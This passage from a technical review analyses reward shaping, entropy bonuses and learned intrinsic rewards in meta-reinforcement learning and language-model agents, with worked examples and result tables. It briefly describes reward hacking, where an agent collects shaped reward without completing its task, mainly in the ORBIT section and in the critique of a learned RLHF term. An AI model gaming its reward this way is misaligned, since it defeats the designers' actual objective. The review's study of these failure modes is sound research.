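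Neither group compared a fixed entropy weight with one that falls to zero, so their results don't show how much the leftover bonus reduces the true return. The inequality above limits this reduction when the entropy is part of the return. Over 10 pulls of a two-armed bandit, the total entropy is at most 6.9, so a weight of 0.001 can reduce the true return by at most 0.007. For a weight of 0.05 the limit is about 0.35, and for a weight of 1 it is too loose to be useful.

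*Learning Not to Learn* (2020) describes recurrent agents trained on two-armed bandits with A2C and an entropy term. The agents explored at first, but the entropy of their choices then quickly vanished. So an entropy term in the training objective does not always produce an agent that explores forever.

The closest experiments on a large entropy bonus come from single tasks. In the 100-lever experiment, the bonus made the agent repeatedly leave the rewarding lever, although it was based on the variety of recent pulls instead of the usual measure, the randomness of the policy. *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a large starting weight on the bonus can outweigh the reward and make the agent too random to use what it has found. To prevent this, the paper shrinks the weight by a constant factor at every update, slowly enough for the agent to explore first.

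An entropy bonus can also discourage useful exploration. In Norman and Clune's dark grid, exploring is worthwhile only if the agent can reliably return to a good object. A bonus that keeps the agent's moves random makes returning less reliable and exploring less worthwhile. This follows from their argument, but they did not test it. Choosing the most likely action after training removes the randomness, but it can't give the agent an exploration strategy it never learned.

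The outer algorithm can also control the learner's entropy weight. In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021), a small network sets that weight from the learner's average reward over its last ten batches of experience. When the outer objective had no entropy term, the usual way of training this network reduced entropy over time. The paper's alternative kept entropy up with a long enough lookahead. So removing the entropy bonus from the outer objective does not ensure that the learner explores the right amount.

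Whether the bonus is needed may depend on the setting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that language models have trained well both with and without one. It suggests that a uniform bonus is inefficient for them, because only a few positions in a model's reasoning have high entropy.

### Exploration without a bonus

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) argue in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that designers often don't need an exploration bonus. They expected an agent trained only on reward to explore if tasks lasted long enough for information to be useful, the agent could remember what it had found, and training gave weight to later rewards.

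They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model to estimate the value of each action from a transcript of its past actions and rewards. They used two sets of tasks: three-armed bandits, and grids in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes and earned a larger reward for getting there faster. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. They scaled the scores so that random play scored 0 and an agent that knew the task scored 1.

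| Average length of a task | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |

In the bandit with 30-episode tasks, the agent received no exploration bonus but still outperformed Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that scored 0.614. The agent's memory held 1,024 tokens (the units of text the model reads). With only 32 tokens, its bandit score fell to −0.052. In the grid, where episodes are longer, 256 tokens were too few, and the score fell to 0.120.

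These comparisons support the claim that reward alone can produce exploration. The loss of exploration in short tasks or with little memory is less informative. If the arms change after every episode, nothing the agent learns about them helps it later, and the Bayes-optimal algorithm wouldn't explore either.

The third condition mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts expected. When they gave later episodes no weight in training, the bandit score hardly changed, while the grid score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. An agent optimal for that objective would never give up reward to learn something for a later episode. They suggest that the network's value estimates vary with the details of the transcript almost like random samples, so that picking the highest one resembles Thompson sampling, though they say they have not established this in theory. If they are right, some of the exploration in the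 bandit is a side effect of the network rather than a result of valuing information.

Their training method also removed the problem that HyperX is meant to solve. The training data came from recordings of uniformly random play, which gave the outer algorithm plenty of exploration that the agent didn't have to produce itself. Random play is enough to sample three arms or find the goal in a small grid, but it almost never gets a simulated runner out of a wide reward-free zone, and it doesn't show an agent reading coordinates on a summit and then walking to a treasure.

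Norman and Clune tested whether RL² agents learn to explore without a bonus in a harder bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives 0.5, and the average rewards of the others come from a normal distribution around 0. The best of those nine averages about 1.5, so it is worth looking for. But four of five agents learned to pull only the first arm, and the mean return over all five was 56, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling. When Norman and Clune changed the first arm's reward to 0, exploring no longer meant giving up reward at first, on average. RL² then learned to explore and got 118, although the task offered less reward.

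## When the shaping term is itself learned

In every case so far, a designer wrote the pseudo-reward, or the rule that produces it, by hand. An outer loop can instead learn it by adjusting a reward function until an inner learner trained on that function does well. Whether a learned pseudo-reward can still make a worse algorithm optimal depends on which loop receives it and how the designer scores the outer loop.

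### Which loop receives the pseudo-reward

| Who receives the pseudo-reward | What the outer loop maximises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outer learner only | True return plus pseudo-reward | The repetition bonus in the two-armed bandit |
| Inner learner only | True return | A learned reward that the inner learner trains on |
| Both | True return plus pseudo-reward | An RL² agent whose simulator adds the bonus to its reward |

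When the outer learner receives the pseudo-reward, the shaped objective can favour the wrong algorithm, as it did in the bandit. When both loops receive it, that problem remains, and the agent also learns to rely on a signal that stops after training. When only the inner learner receives it, the outer loop still optimises the designer's objective. The pseudo-reward changes how the inner learner learns, and the outer loop favours that change only if the true return rises.

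In practice the loops are harder to separate. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that they share data, so an exploration method meant for one may affect the other. The outer loop may also optimise something other than the true reward. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) learns a reward for the inner learner. In its experiments, hand-shaped task rewards are available during meta-training, but only sparse ones are available at test time. An outer loop that maximises hand-shaped rewards can pick up whatever bias they contain.

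### Adjusting a reward by its effect on learning

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced LIRPG, a practical method for the inner-only arrangement. Unlike an RL² agent, its inner learner is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that changes its own weights as it trains. The policy has weights θ, and a network with weights η gives an extra reward for each action in each state. J(θ) is the policy's expected true return, B_η(θ) is its expected return in learned reward, and λ scales the learned reward. Each round of training has two steps.

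1. The policy takes a gradient step on both rewards together:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ [ J(θ) + λB_η(θ) ]

2. The reward network takes a gradient step on the true return of the updated policy:

η′ = η + β ∇_θ′ J(θ′) · ∂θ′/∂η

Here α and β are step sizes. The last factor is the effect of the reward network on the policy's step. J(θ) doesn't depend on η, so only the learned reward contributes to it:

∂θ′/∂η = αλ ∇_η ∇_θ B_η(θ)

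Estimating J(θ′) would normally require a new episode with the updated policy. LIRPG reuses the old episode and reweights each action by how much more or less likely the updated policy is to take it.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the correction at work. An agent picks the good arm of a bandit with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that arm pays 0.8 more on average than the bad one. The reward network currently gives a bonus of b = 1 for pulling the bad arm. At θ = 0 the policy's gradient is

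p(1 − p)(0.8 − b) = 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05

With α = λ = 1, p falls from 0.5 to about 0.488. The bonus has therefore pushed the agent towards the bad arm. The true return falls by about 0.05 for each unit added to b, so the outer step lowers b. Once b is below 0.8, the policy moves towards the good arm. A fixed bonus of 1 would have kept pushing the agent until it always pulled the bad arm.

The outer step doesn't stop at b = 0, because a penalty on the bad arm makes the agent learn even faster. The learned reward is therefore whatever makes the next policy update most useful, rather than an estimate of how good an action is.

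Scoring the outer loop on true return removes the simplest form of the problem. Let A_η be the inner learner that trains with reward network η. A perfect outer loop finds the η with the highest true return J(A_η). If the network can output zero everywhere, that maximum is at least as high as the return without shaping, and it can be higher because the inner learner has a fixed update rule and limited experience. Zheng and colleagues argue that such a learner will often miss the optimal policy, so a reward that changes which policy is optimal may still lead it to a better policy than it would otherwise reach.

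*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes the two-level problem and allows for a rule that selects among the policies that are optimal under the shaped reward. The rule matters because these policies can differ in true return.

LIRPG beat A2C without the learned reward on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine. But Zheng and colleagues searched over the two settings specific to LIRPG and plotted the best results, while they left A2C at its defaults. They also compared the methods on five simulated robots, where they did not tune for each robot and gave the agent its accumulated true reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward helped on four robots and hurt on the fifth. On three of the five, a policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both the learned and true rewards.

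### Learning a potential from many tasks

LIRPG learns its reward during training on a single task. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, learned a shaping term from a distribution of tasks and required it to be potential-based.

The ideal potential for a single task is V\*(s), the highest expected return from state s. Under it, the expected shaped reward for an action is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. This is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the agent can recognize a mistake from the immediate reward.

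V\* differs from task to task, so Zou and colleagues meta-learned a starting estimate. For each sampled task i, a value network with weights θ takes one Q-learning step, which gives adapted weights θᵢ. The outer loop then pulls the starting estimate towards the adapted ones:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ E‖Q_θ − Q_θᵢ‖²

This outer loss is a distance between value estimates, not the true return. A bad estimate leaves the best policy unchanged only because the shaping term has the form γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s), provided the potential is zero at the end of each episode.

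The task was to balance poles of random length on a cart, with a maximum return of 200. On 40 new poles, agents that adapted both the potential and the policy network reached 200 after 4 updates. MAML, which meta-learns only the starting weights, needed 8 updates. The potential alone also sped up learning in agents that started from random weights. Some of these agents chose a continuous force, although meta-training had used only two fixed forces. The potential could be reused with the new actions because it depends only on the state.

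LIRPG checks its shaping term against true return, and the method of Zou and colleagues restricts the term's form, but neither does both. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* sorted 21 entries for adaptive shaping methods by how they adjust the term and what they guarantee. None both selected the term by measured return and preserved the exact optimum. The survey treats this as a gap in the work it reviewed, not as proof that the two can't be combined.

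### Short-horizon bias

An outer loop that scores true return can still choose a bad shaping term if it scores too little of the inner learner's training. Training the inner learner to completion for every outer update usually takes too much compute. LIRPG accounts for the effect of only one policy update.

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in ordinary neural network training, where the outer loop tuned the learning rate and momentum. In their simplest model, the loss is a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and each gradient is noisy. Cutting the learning rate damps the noise in the steep directions, so the loss drops at once, but the parameters then barely move along the shallow directions, where most of the later gains are. With 1,000 dimensions, a schedule that minimised the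 loss one step ahead ended with a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, while a schedule chosen to minimise the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. Without the noise, the two schedules did equally well.

The same bias appeared when training a network to recognise handwritten digits. At step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule chosen for its results after 100 steps than with one chosen for its results after 20,000 steps.

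Wu and colleagues ran the outer optimiser long enough that its own failures could not explain the result. They warn against relying on a weak outer optimiser to hide the bias, since a better one would then make the final network worse. The repetition bonus had the same property, although there the reward was wrong and here only the horizon is. (A strong outer loop can also pursue incentives that the designer didn't intend, which is a separate problem.)

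This bias does not arise when the outer loop scores the learner over its whole period of use, as in the two-armed bandit.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) directly tested how the horizon affects learned rewards. In one of its grid worlds, an agent can collect objects A, B and C. Their values are drawn at the start of each lifetime, with A between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, and stay fixed for the many episodes of that lifetime.

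If the agent collects one object per episode, C is the best choice for a single episode, with an average value of 0.25 compared with 0 for A. But the better of A and C is worth about 0.40 on average, so after four episodes, an agent that tries A, then C, and then keeps the better one is ahead on average of an agent that always takes C. An outer loop that scores single episodes counts the visit to A as a loss, even though it uses only true rewards.

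Zheng and colleagues therefore scored the outer loop on true return over the whole lifetime. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, so they backpropagated through only a few and used a learned value function to estimate the rest of the return. Scoring the lifetime instead of the episode helped in three of their four environments. The bias would return if the value function undervalued later episodes.

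A policy that is optimal over a short horizon can be arbitrarily bad over the whole task. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs an ordinary task in which one action is best over the first H steps but leads to a penalty of M just after them, where M can be any size.

### A reward that fits one learner and one set of tasks

LIRPG builds on a definition of the best learned reward as the one that works best for a particular agent in a particular environment. This reward helps by making up for that agent's weaknesses, so a different agent may need a different reward.

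The evidence that a learned reward can help different kinds of agents is fairly encouraging. Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained their reward network with actor-critic agents and found that it also helped Q-learning agents and agents whose movement controls were reversed. RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed controls. The learned reward depends on what happens to the agent's state, so it still applies when a different action causes the same change. With the original controls, however, RL² did better than agents trained with the learned reward, because it starts with a useful policy and they start from random behaviour.

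These transfer tests changed the agent but kept the task distribution, and the learned rewards reflected that distribution. In a world with one hidden goal per lifetime, the reward encouraged the agent to search until it found the goal and then stop. The learned rewards also penalized approaching object B, which was never worth more than C. Both incentives suit the training tasks, but in a world with a second, richer goal, the same reward would probably teach the agent to settle for the first, as the repetition bonus did. Nobody tested this prediction, which is based on what the network learned to reward.

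*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores its outer loop on validation levels that the inner learner didn't train on. This should favour rewards that teach behaviour that works beyond the training levels, but it helps less if the tasks in use also differ from the validation levels.

### A learned term in training from human feedback

To train a language model from human feedback, engineers usually first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned term Φ to the reward model's score R for a response y to a prompt x:

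R̂(x, y) = R(x, y) + 0.3 Φ(x, y)

Φ is a small network that Chu trains on 64 auxiliary tasks and then freezes. Its loss has three parts. The first pushes the total score of the preferred response above that of the rejected response, the second favours a wide spread of scores, and the third penalises the squared distance between Φ and the nearest potential-based term.

Only the language model trains on Φ, as in the inner-only arrangement. But the outer training just ranks pairs of responses. It never trains a language model on Φ and scores the result, so it lacks the protection that this scoring provides, and the claim that Φ leaves the best policy unchanged depends on the penalty.

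Chu trained Llama 3 8B and reported averages over three runs. PPO, DPO, GRPO and DAPO are standard methods for training on preferences or rewards.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | MT-Bench (score) | MATH (accuracy) | IFEval (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.6% | 7.95 | 38.7% | 68.9% |
| DPO | 80.4% | 8.12 | 39.5% | 71.0% |
| GRPO | 84.3% | 8.58 | 44.5% | 74.8% |
| DAPO | 86.9% | 8.81 | 47.8% | 77.3% |
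| GRPO with Φ | 90.8% | 9.14 | 53.4% | 81.2% |

The comparison between GRPO with and without Φ is the most informative, because only the reward differs. But these benchmarks measure the quality of responses, not whether the best policy stayed the same. To assess that, Chu relies on the penalty, which ended at 0.0034. Chu infers that Φ can change the ranking of responses by at most about 0.001 and calls this negligible.

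That figure treats an average as a maximum. The penalty is a mean squared error, so a typical error is √0.0034 ≈ 0.06, but the penalty would be the same if Φ were off by 3 on one response in 2,650 and exact on the rest. Those rare responses would gain 0.9 in reward, more than the standard deviation of 0.80 in the original model's scores. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, so it could well find them. Chu limits how sharply the network's output can change, which makes isolated errors less likely, but does not report a measured maximum.

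Even knowing the maximum error would give a weaker guarantee than the theorem. If the error changes no policy's return by more than δ, the best policy under the shaped reward can still earn up to 2δ less of the original reward than the optimal policy. Under the theorem's condition, this loss is zero.

A more basic problem remains even when the penalty is zero. Chu writes the potential-based form as a sum over the tokens of a response. Without discounting, the sum reduces to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the empty one. According to Chu's proof, this total doesn't depend on the policy, but the policy chooses the finished response. A worse response with a higher final potential can therefore receive more total reward, as in Grześ's example of the two end states, even though Φ has exactly the required form.

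Setting the final potential to zero would fix this, but Φ would then add the same amount to every response to a given prompt. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the term would have no effect on training. The gain of 6.5 points on AlpacaEval must therefore come from changes in how the reward ranks responses. These changes may well be an improvement, since the original reward model only approximates what people prefer. Chu notes that departing from potential form seems to help in practice. The departure also makes Φ a correction to the reward model, not a neutral aid to training.

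## Shaped rewards in language-model agents trained on many tasks

Chu's language model wrote one response to each prompt. Many newer language-model agents get several attempts at the same task and can read their earlier attempts. Training such an agent on many tasks with reinforcement learning is meta-learning in the sense used here.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task, such as a Minesweeper board or a purchase in a simulated web shop. After a failed attempt, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The transcript and the reflection stay in its context and serve the same role as the hidden state in RL². The attempts end when the model succeeds, which earns a reward of 10.

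The table compares LaMer with the best of four methods that trained the same model on single attempts. Both used the same number of attempts per weight update.

| Task | Single-attempt training: success in 1 attempt | Within 3 attempts | LaMer: success in 1 attempt | Within 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
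| Web shop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the web shop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better by the third, as expected of an agent that gives up some early success for information.

### Where the comparison is loose

An RL² network starts from random weights and learns only from its training tasks, while a language model already knows a lot from pretraining. A shaped reward may therefore strengthen a habit the language model already had, and the outer algorithm may never try strategies that the pretrained model would almost never produce.

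The task distribution is also vague. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* describes a method, ORBIT, that trains models on five games and tests them on two others, Maze and Mastermind. The Bayes-optimal algorithm is defined for a particular task distribution, and nobody has written down one that includes all seven games.

For most of these tasks, nobody can compute the optimum. Mastermind is an exception, because ORBIT could list every possible guess and answer. For Maze, ORBIT used a planner whose reward includes a bonus for entering new squares, so the planner is not exactly optimal for reaching the goal. Without a known optimum, a low success rate could come from over-exploitation, poor search by the outer algorithm, or overfitting to the training tasks.

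### A test with a known optimum

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, avoided this problem by building a task small enough to solve exactly. The agent has to identify a hidden target. It can call tools that give noisy evidence, and each call reduces the reward for a correct answer. The tools' error rates and reward penalties, the starting probabilities and the limit on calls vary between tasks, so no fixed sequence of calls works for every task. The agent never sees its reward.

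They trained Transformers, the type of network behind language models, under several rewards. Two matter most here:

- An outcome reward, which the agent receives only for its final answer.
- A one-step process reward, which scores each call by how much it improves the evidence, minus its cost. Each call gets credit only for its own score.

Agents trained with the outcome reward behaved most like the Bayes-optimal algorithm, and those trained with the one-step process reward most like the knowledge-gradient rule, which makes a call only if that single call is worth its cost.

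A small example, not from the paper, shows how the two differ. Suppose the agent believes that answer A is correct with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2. A tool gives the right answer 75% of the time, and each call reduces the final reward by 2%.

- Answering immediately is worth 0.8.
- Calling the tool once and then answering is worth 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784. One reading in favour of B only lowers the probability of A to 0.57, so the agent would answer A anyway.
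- Calling once, and calling again only if the first reading favours B, is worth about 0.840. Two readings in favour of B are enough to change the answer.

The knowledge-gradient rule stops before the first call because that call, considered by itself, loses 0.016. This is over-exploitation in the strict sense, since the agent settles on A sooner than the Bayes-optimal algorithm would.

The cause is how the reward assigns credit. Suppose each call is scored by the change in the value of answering now. The first call scores −0.016, and the possible second call adds 0.056 on average. The sum, 0.040, equals the advantage of the better plan. If the first call gets credit for a fraction γ of the second call's score, making the first call is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.29.

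Wu and colleagues varied this fraction in their own task. The best behaviour under the process reward matched the knowledge-gradient rule at 0 and the Bayes-optimal algorithm at 1. On test histories where the two disagree, the trained agents switched from the knowledge-gradient rule to the Bayes-optimal algorithm between 0.5 and 0.7. Somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, the process reward stopped favouring any wrong action on these histories, and the agents' behaviour hardly changed at higher fractions.

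A third condition used a potential-based process reward with small disturbances that cancel over the task. The agents stayed close to the Bayes-optimal algorithm, as the theorem predicts.

The team then repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English. Outcome reward again led to nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour, and the one-step process reward again led to knowledge-gradient behaviour, even when the descriptions had new wording. The team did not train the language model with the potential-based reward, so the evidence that a potential preserves the algorithm comes only from the symbolic version of the task.

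The experiment by Wu and colleagues is the closest counterpart of the two-armed bandit experiment in a language model, but the task is still artificial. The prompt tells the model how reliable each tool is, and the model chooses from a fixed list of actions. Wu and colleagues also compare the model's behaviour with a short list of known rules, so they can identify the nearest rule but not the algorithm the network runs.

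### Counting successes only

ORBIT trains a model on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The model plays three episodes of the same task, and its reward is the number of episodes it wins. The team did not use any process rewards that the games provide.

The first was to prevent reward hacking, in which the agent collects the extra reward without completing the task. This is the concern that the theory supports. A success count adds nothing to the true reward, so it can't make a worse algorithm optimal if the designer wants as many successes as possible over the three episodes.

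The second problem was scale. If one game gives rewards ten times as large as another, it contributes much larger updates to the shared weights, so a network that can't play every game perfectly will favour the game with the larger rewards. This is different from over-exploitation because the model can tell which game it is playing, so the larger rewards don't change the best way to play each game.

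The third concerned the outer algorithm, GRPO, which compares whole trajectories and therefore makes little use of rewards for individual steps.

The table shows success in the third episode on the two unseen games, for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The model trained with ORBIT also explored more after a failure. In Maze, when it failed the first episode, it visited 4.7 new states on average in the second, compared with 4.1 after single-episode training and 1.6 before training.

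The team did not test a version of ORBIT with process rewards. Like ORBIT, the baseline received a reward only for success, so the comparison shows the benefit of training across several episodes but not whether process rewards would have done harm.

### Rewards for progress

Other groups add progress rewards because success is rare. These rewards are usually differences between successive scores, so they resemble potential-based shaping. They cancel over an episode only if the final score is subtracted at the end.

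Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, reward improvement from one attempt to the next. If Rₙ is the reward of attempt n, the agent receives

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

over three attempts. The sum leaves only the last attempt. If the designer cares about all three, this reward encourages over-exploration, as with the robot chef whose first attempts don't count.

Their training also discounts later attempts by a factor of 0.6. With the same discounting as LaMer, the total becomes

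R₁ + 0.6(R₂ − R₁) + 0.36(R₃ − R₂) = 0.4R₁ + 0.24R₂ + 0.36R₃

The first attempt now has slightly more weight than the last, although the stated aim is to optimise the last. Summing the unshaped rewards with the same discount would give R₁ + 0.6R₂ + 0.36R₃, which puts about 18% of the weight on the last attempt, compared with 36% under shaping.

In one comparison, the improvement reward reached 91.4% on a set of household tasks, and the plain sum reached 89.8%. In the web shop, the improvement reward reached 100%, while the plain sum barely improved from one attempt to the next. Jiang and colleagues got 89.1% in the web shop with the plain sum and the same base model, so the plain sum's failure in the first comparison probably depends on other details of training.

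In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea within a single answer. They divide a model's reasoning on a mathematics problem into blocks and treat each block as an attempt. At the end of a block, they interrupt the model, make it answer, and estimate its chance of being right. The progress reward for a block is the change in that chance.

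Over a whole answer, the progress rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first. The first estimate comes before any reasoning, so it is the same for every answer to the problem. The last estimate is roughly the chance of final success, so the bonus counts success a second time and should leave the ranking of answers about the same. The bonus also doesn't reward speed. An answer that reaches a 90% chance of success after one block gets the same total as one that needs ten, although the first has much lower regret by the team's own measure.

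Their written training objective doesn't cancel in this way. Each block starts from text that an earlier version of the model wrote, and it gets credit only for its own gain. If the model tried a doubtful approach in one block and it led to a gain two blocks later, the earlier block would get no credit for that gain, like the first tool call in the example above. In their experiments, however, they gave the reward once, at the end of the whole reasoning trace.

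Adding the progress reward to the outcome reward raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 55.9% for one model and from 46.0% to 47.1% for another. The optimum is unknown, so these gains could come from easier training or from a change in which way of reasoning scores best.

*Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Its progress score equals 1 only when the agent passes the task's final check, and every passing attempt scores higher than every failing one. The score does not return to zero at the end, so the agent keeps its reward for partial progress.

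Training can favour a worse algorithm even when every success scores higher than every failure, because it maximises the average score. Suppose a cautious approach always scores 0.9 without passing, while a bold one passes 80% of the time, scoring 1, and otherwise scores 0. The cautious approach averages 0.9 and the bold one 0.8, so training favours an agent that never completes the task. The designers may accept this risk because an agent rewarded only for passing may learn nothing on very hard tasks.

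*TACO* (2026) uses a similar difference to reward tool use and cites the 1999 theorem in support. But the last score remains in the total. The paper also uses an approximate score and applies the signal to whole trajectories with GRPO. It describes the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the full method.

### Rewards for finishing quickly

LaMer rewards speed through its discount rather than through an explicit bonus. Success counts 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. With a discount of 1, the objective would be the chance of succeeding within three attempts, which is the metric Jiang and colleagues report.

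In LaMer's results, if we ignore discounting within an attempt, the Minesweeper agent trained on single attempts would score higher than LaMer's agent for any discount between attempts below about 0.36. The threshold in the web shop is about 0.33. In both environments, a discount of 0.3 would therefore give the higher score to the agent that explores less.

Jiang and colleagues got the best three-attempt results with a discount of about 0.6 in Sokoban and the web shop, and about 0.9 in Minesweeper. A discount close to 1 matches the three-attempt measure best, so the lower values probably helped by making training easier.

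A penalty on response length doesn't cancel, because its total depends on how much the model writes. When Qu and colleagues tested one on the first of their two models, average accuracy fell from 54.5% before this round of training to 50.8% after it. They warn that rewarding success in the fewest tokens can make a model commit to an answer too early. A designer who pays for every token might still prefer the shorter answers, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove over-exploitation.

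Yang and colleagues penalise long responses as well as invalid actions. In their two board and card games, the length penalty can reach 2, while a win is worth 10 and a loss −10. A response that incurs the full penalty is therefore worthwhile only if it turns a loss into a win at least 10% of the time.

A length term can also take a form that cancels. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to estimate the remaining length of a response and proposes the estimate as a potential. The paper notes that the estimate depends on the current policy, so the usual guarantee doesn't directly apply when both change during training. If the same fixed version of the estimate is used for a whole batch and is zero at the end of each response, the terms still cancel for that batch, but terms that cancel can't make shorter responses optimal.

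### A speed bonus on unfamiliar systems

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, tested speed bonuses separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to investigate unfamiliar computer systems, each with a goal that a program can check. The agent had up to 20 rounds in training, each consisting of one response from the model and the actions it requested. The training systems came from templates with varying details, and the held-out systems used the same templates with different details.

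Every version of the reward gave 1 for success, −1 for failure, and a small penalty for malformed actions. The round bonus added 1 − H/20 for a success in round H. The time bonus added at most 0.1 for using less computing time. The team left out process rewards because it had no reliable way to check partial progress.

| Reward | Held-out success within 5 rounds, best checkpoint | Within 20 rounds, best checkpoint | Within 20 rounds, last checkpoint |
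|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

At the last checkpoint, the round bonus lowered held-out success by 8 points, with or without the time bonus. Agents trained with the round bonus often tried familiar actions in the first round, before they had seen any evidence that those actions would work.

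Neither bonus cancels out. The agent receives both only on success, so every success still scores higher than every failure, but here too the best algorithm may not get the highest average reward. An agent that always succeeds in round 12 averages 1.4. An agent that succeeds in round 2 with probability p, and otherwise fails, averages 2.9p − 1. The second agent scores higher whenever p is above 83%, although it fails more often.

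A wrong guess usually uses up only one round. If investigating first leads to success in round 8, then guessing first raises the average reward whenever the guess works more than one time in eight. Guessing first can therefore be sensible on the training systems, but it does harm if the agent also becomes worse at investigating when its guesses fail.

The result is not clear evidence of over-exploitation in the strict sense, which would require comparing the agent with the Bayes-optimal algorithm for its training tasks. Between the best and last checkpoints, held-out success fell under every reward, including the one without a bonus, while success on the training systems stayed high. Normann and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. An agent that has learned which actions usually work on the training systems may be choosing correctly there, even if the same choices fail elsewhere.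 They also report what agents did in the first round, but not whether agents kept repeating a familiar action after it had failed, as the bandit agent did.

The 8-point difference is also uncertain. Each success rate comes from 100 runs, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of 5 to 6 points. Averaging the two comparisons reduces this to about 4 points, so the effect is about two standard errors from zero, before accounting for variation between training runs.

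The time bonus also rewards speed and doesn't cancel, yet the agents trained with it alone ended 4 points above those trained on success only. The maximum time bonus was a tenth of the maximum round bonus. Normann and colleagues did not vary the weights, so the bonuses' effects could differ because of their size or what they measure.

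## Finding out which algorithm was learned

Several tests can distinguish over-exploitation from other causes of a low success rate, such as overfitting and too little training. Some need only a training log, while others need a solved version of the task or many extra training runs.

### Logging the true return and the shaped return

The shaped return can climb during training while the true return falls. Logging the two separately shows when this happens, and it takes almost no extra work because the training code already computes both. In Mountain Car, Lidayan and colleagues found that a direct bonus taught cars to avoid the flag. A car that stays away gets a true return of −200, the lowest possible, but training would have appeared successful in a log of the shaped return alone.

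The log is less useful when the true return rises but levels off too low. In the two-armed bandit with the repetition bonus, the true return would climb from 5, the average for random play, to about 8.10. A successful run looks much the same but reaches 8.38, so the designer needs a second run without the bonus to see the shortfall.

A gap of 0.28 is small but measurable. Mikulik and colleagues reduced the noise in such comparisons by scoring each pull with the arm's real payout probability, which the designer knows but the agent doesn't, instead of the actual win or loss. With this scoring, the gap has a standard error of about 0.06 when each agent is tested on 1,000 tasks.

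Results on individual tasks are more informative than the average. The agent that is best under the bonus pulls the bad arm all ten times in 5% of tasks, while the Bayes-optimal agent does so in less than 0.02%.

### Working out the best possible regret

Even the best learner incurs some regret while it learns. This unavoidable regret makes up about two thirds of the bonus-trained agent's regret in the two-armed bandit. To separate it from the avoidable regret, the designer has to work out how well the best learner can do.

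For small tasks, dynamic programming gives the exact answer by working backwards from the last step. Suppose one arm always pays 0.6 and the other pays 1 with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With one pull left, the certain arm is better, because the unknown one pays 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, trying the unknown arm first is worth 0.5 plus the value of the better arm afterwards. After a win, the unknown arm's chance of paying rises to 2/3, and after a loss it falls to 1/3, so the total is

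0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.6 ≈ 1.133

The certain arm gives 1.2. The values for two pulls then go into the calculation for three, and so on.

| Pulls left | Value of taking the certain arm now | Value of trying the unknown arm now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 |

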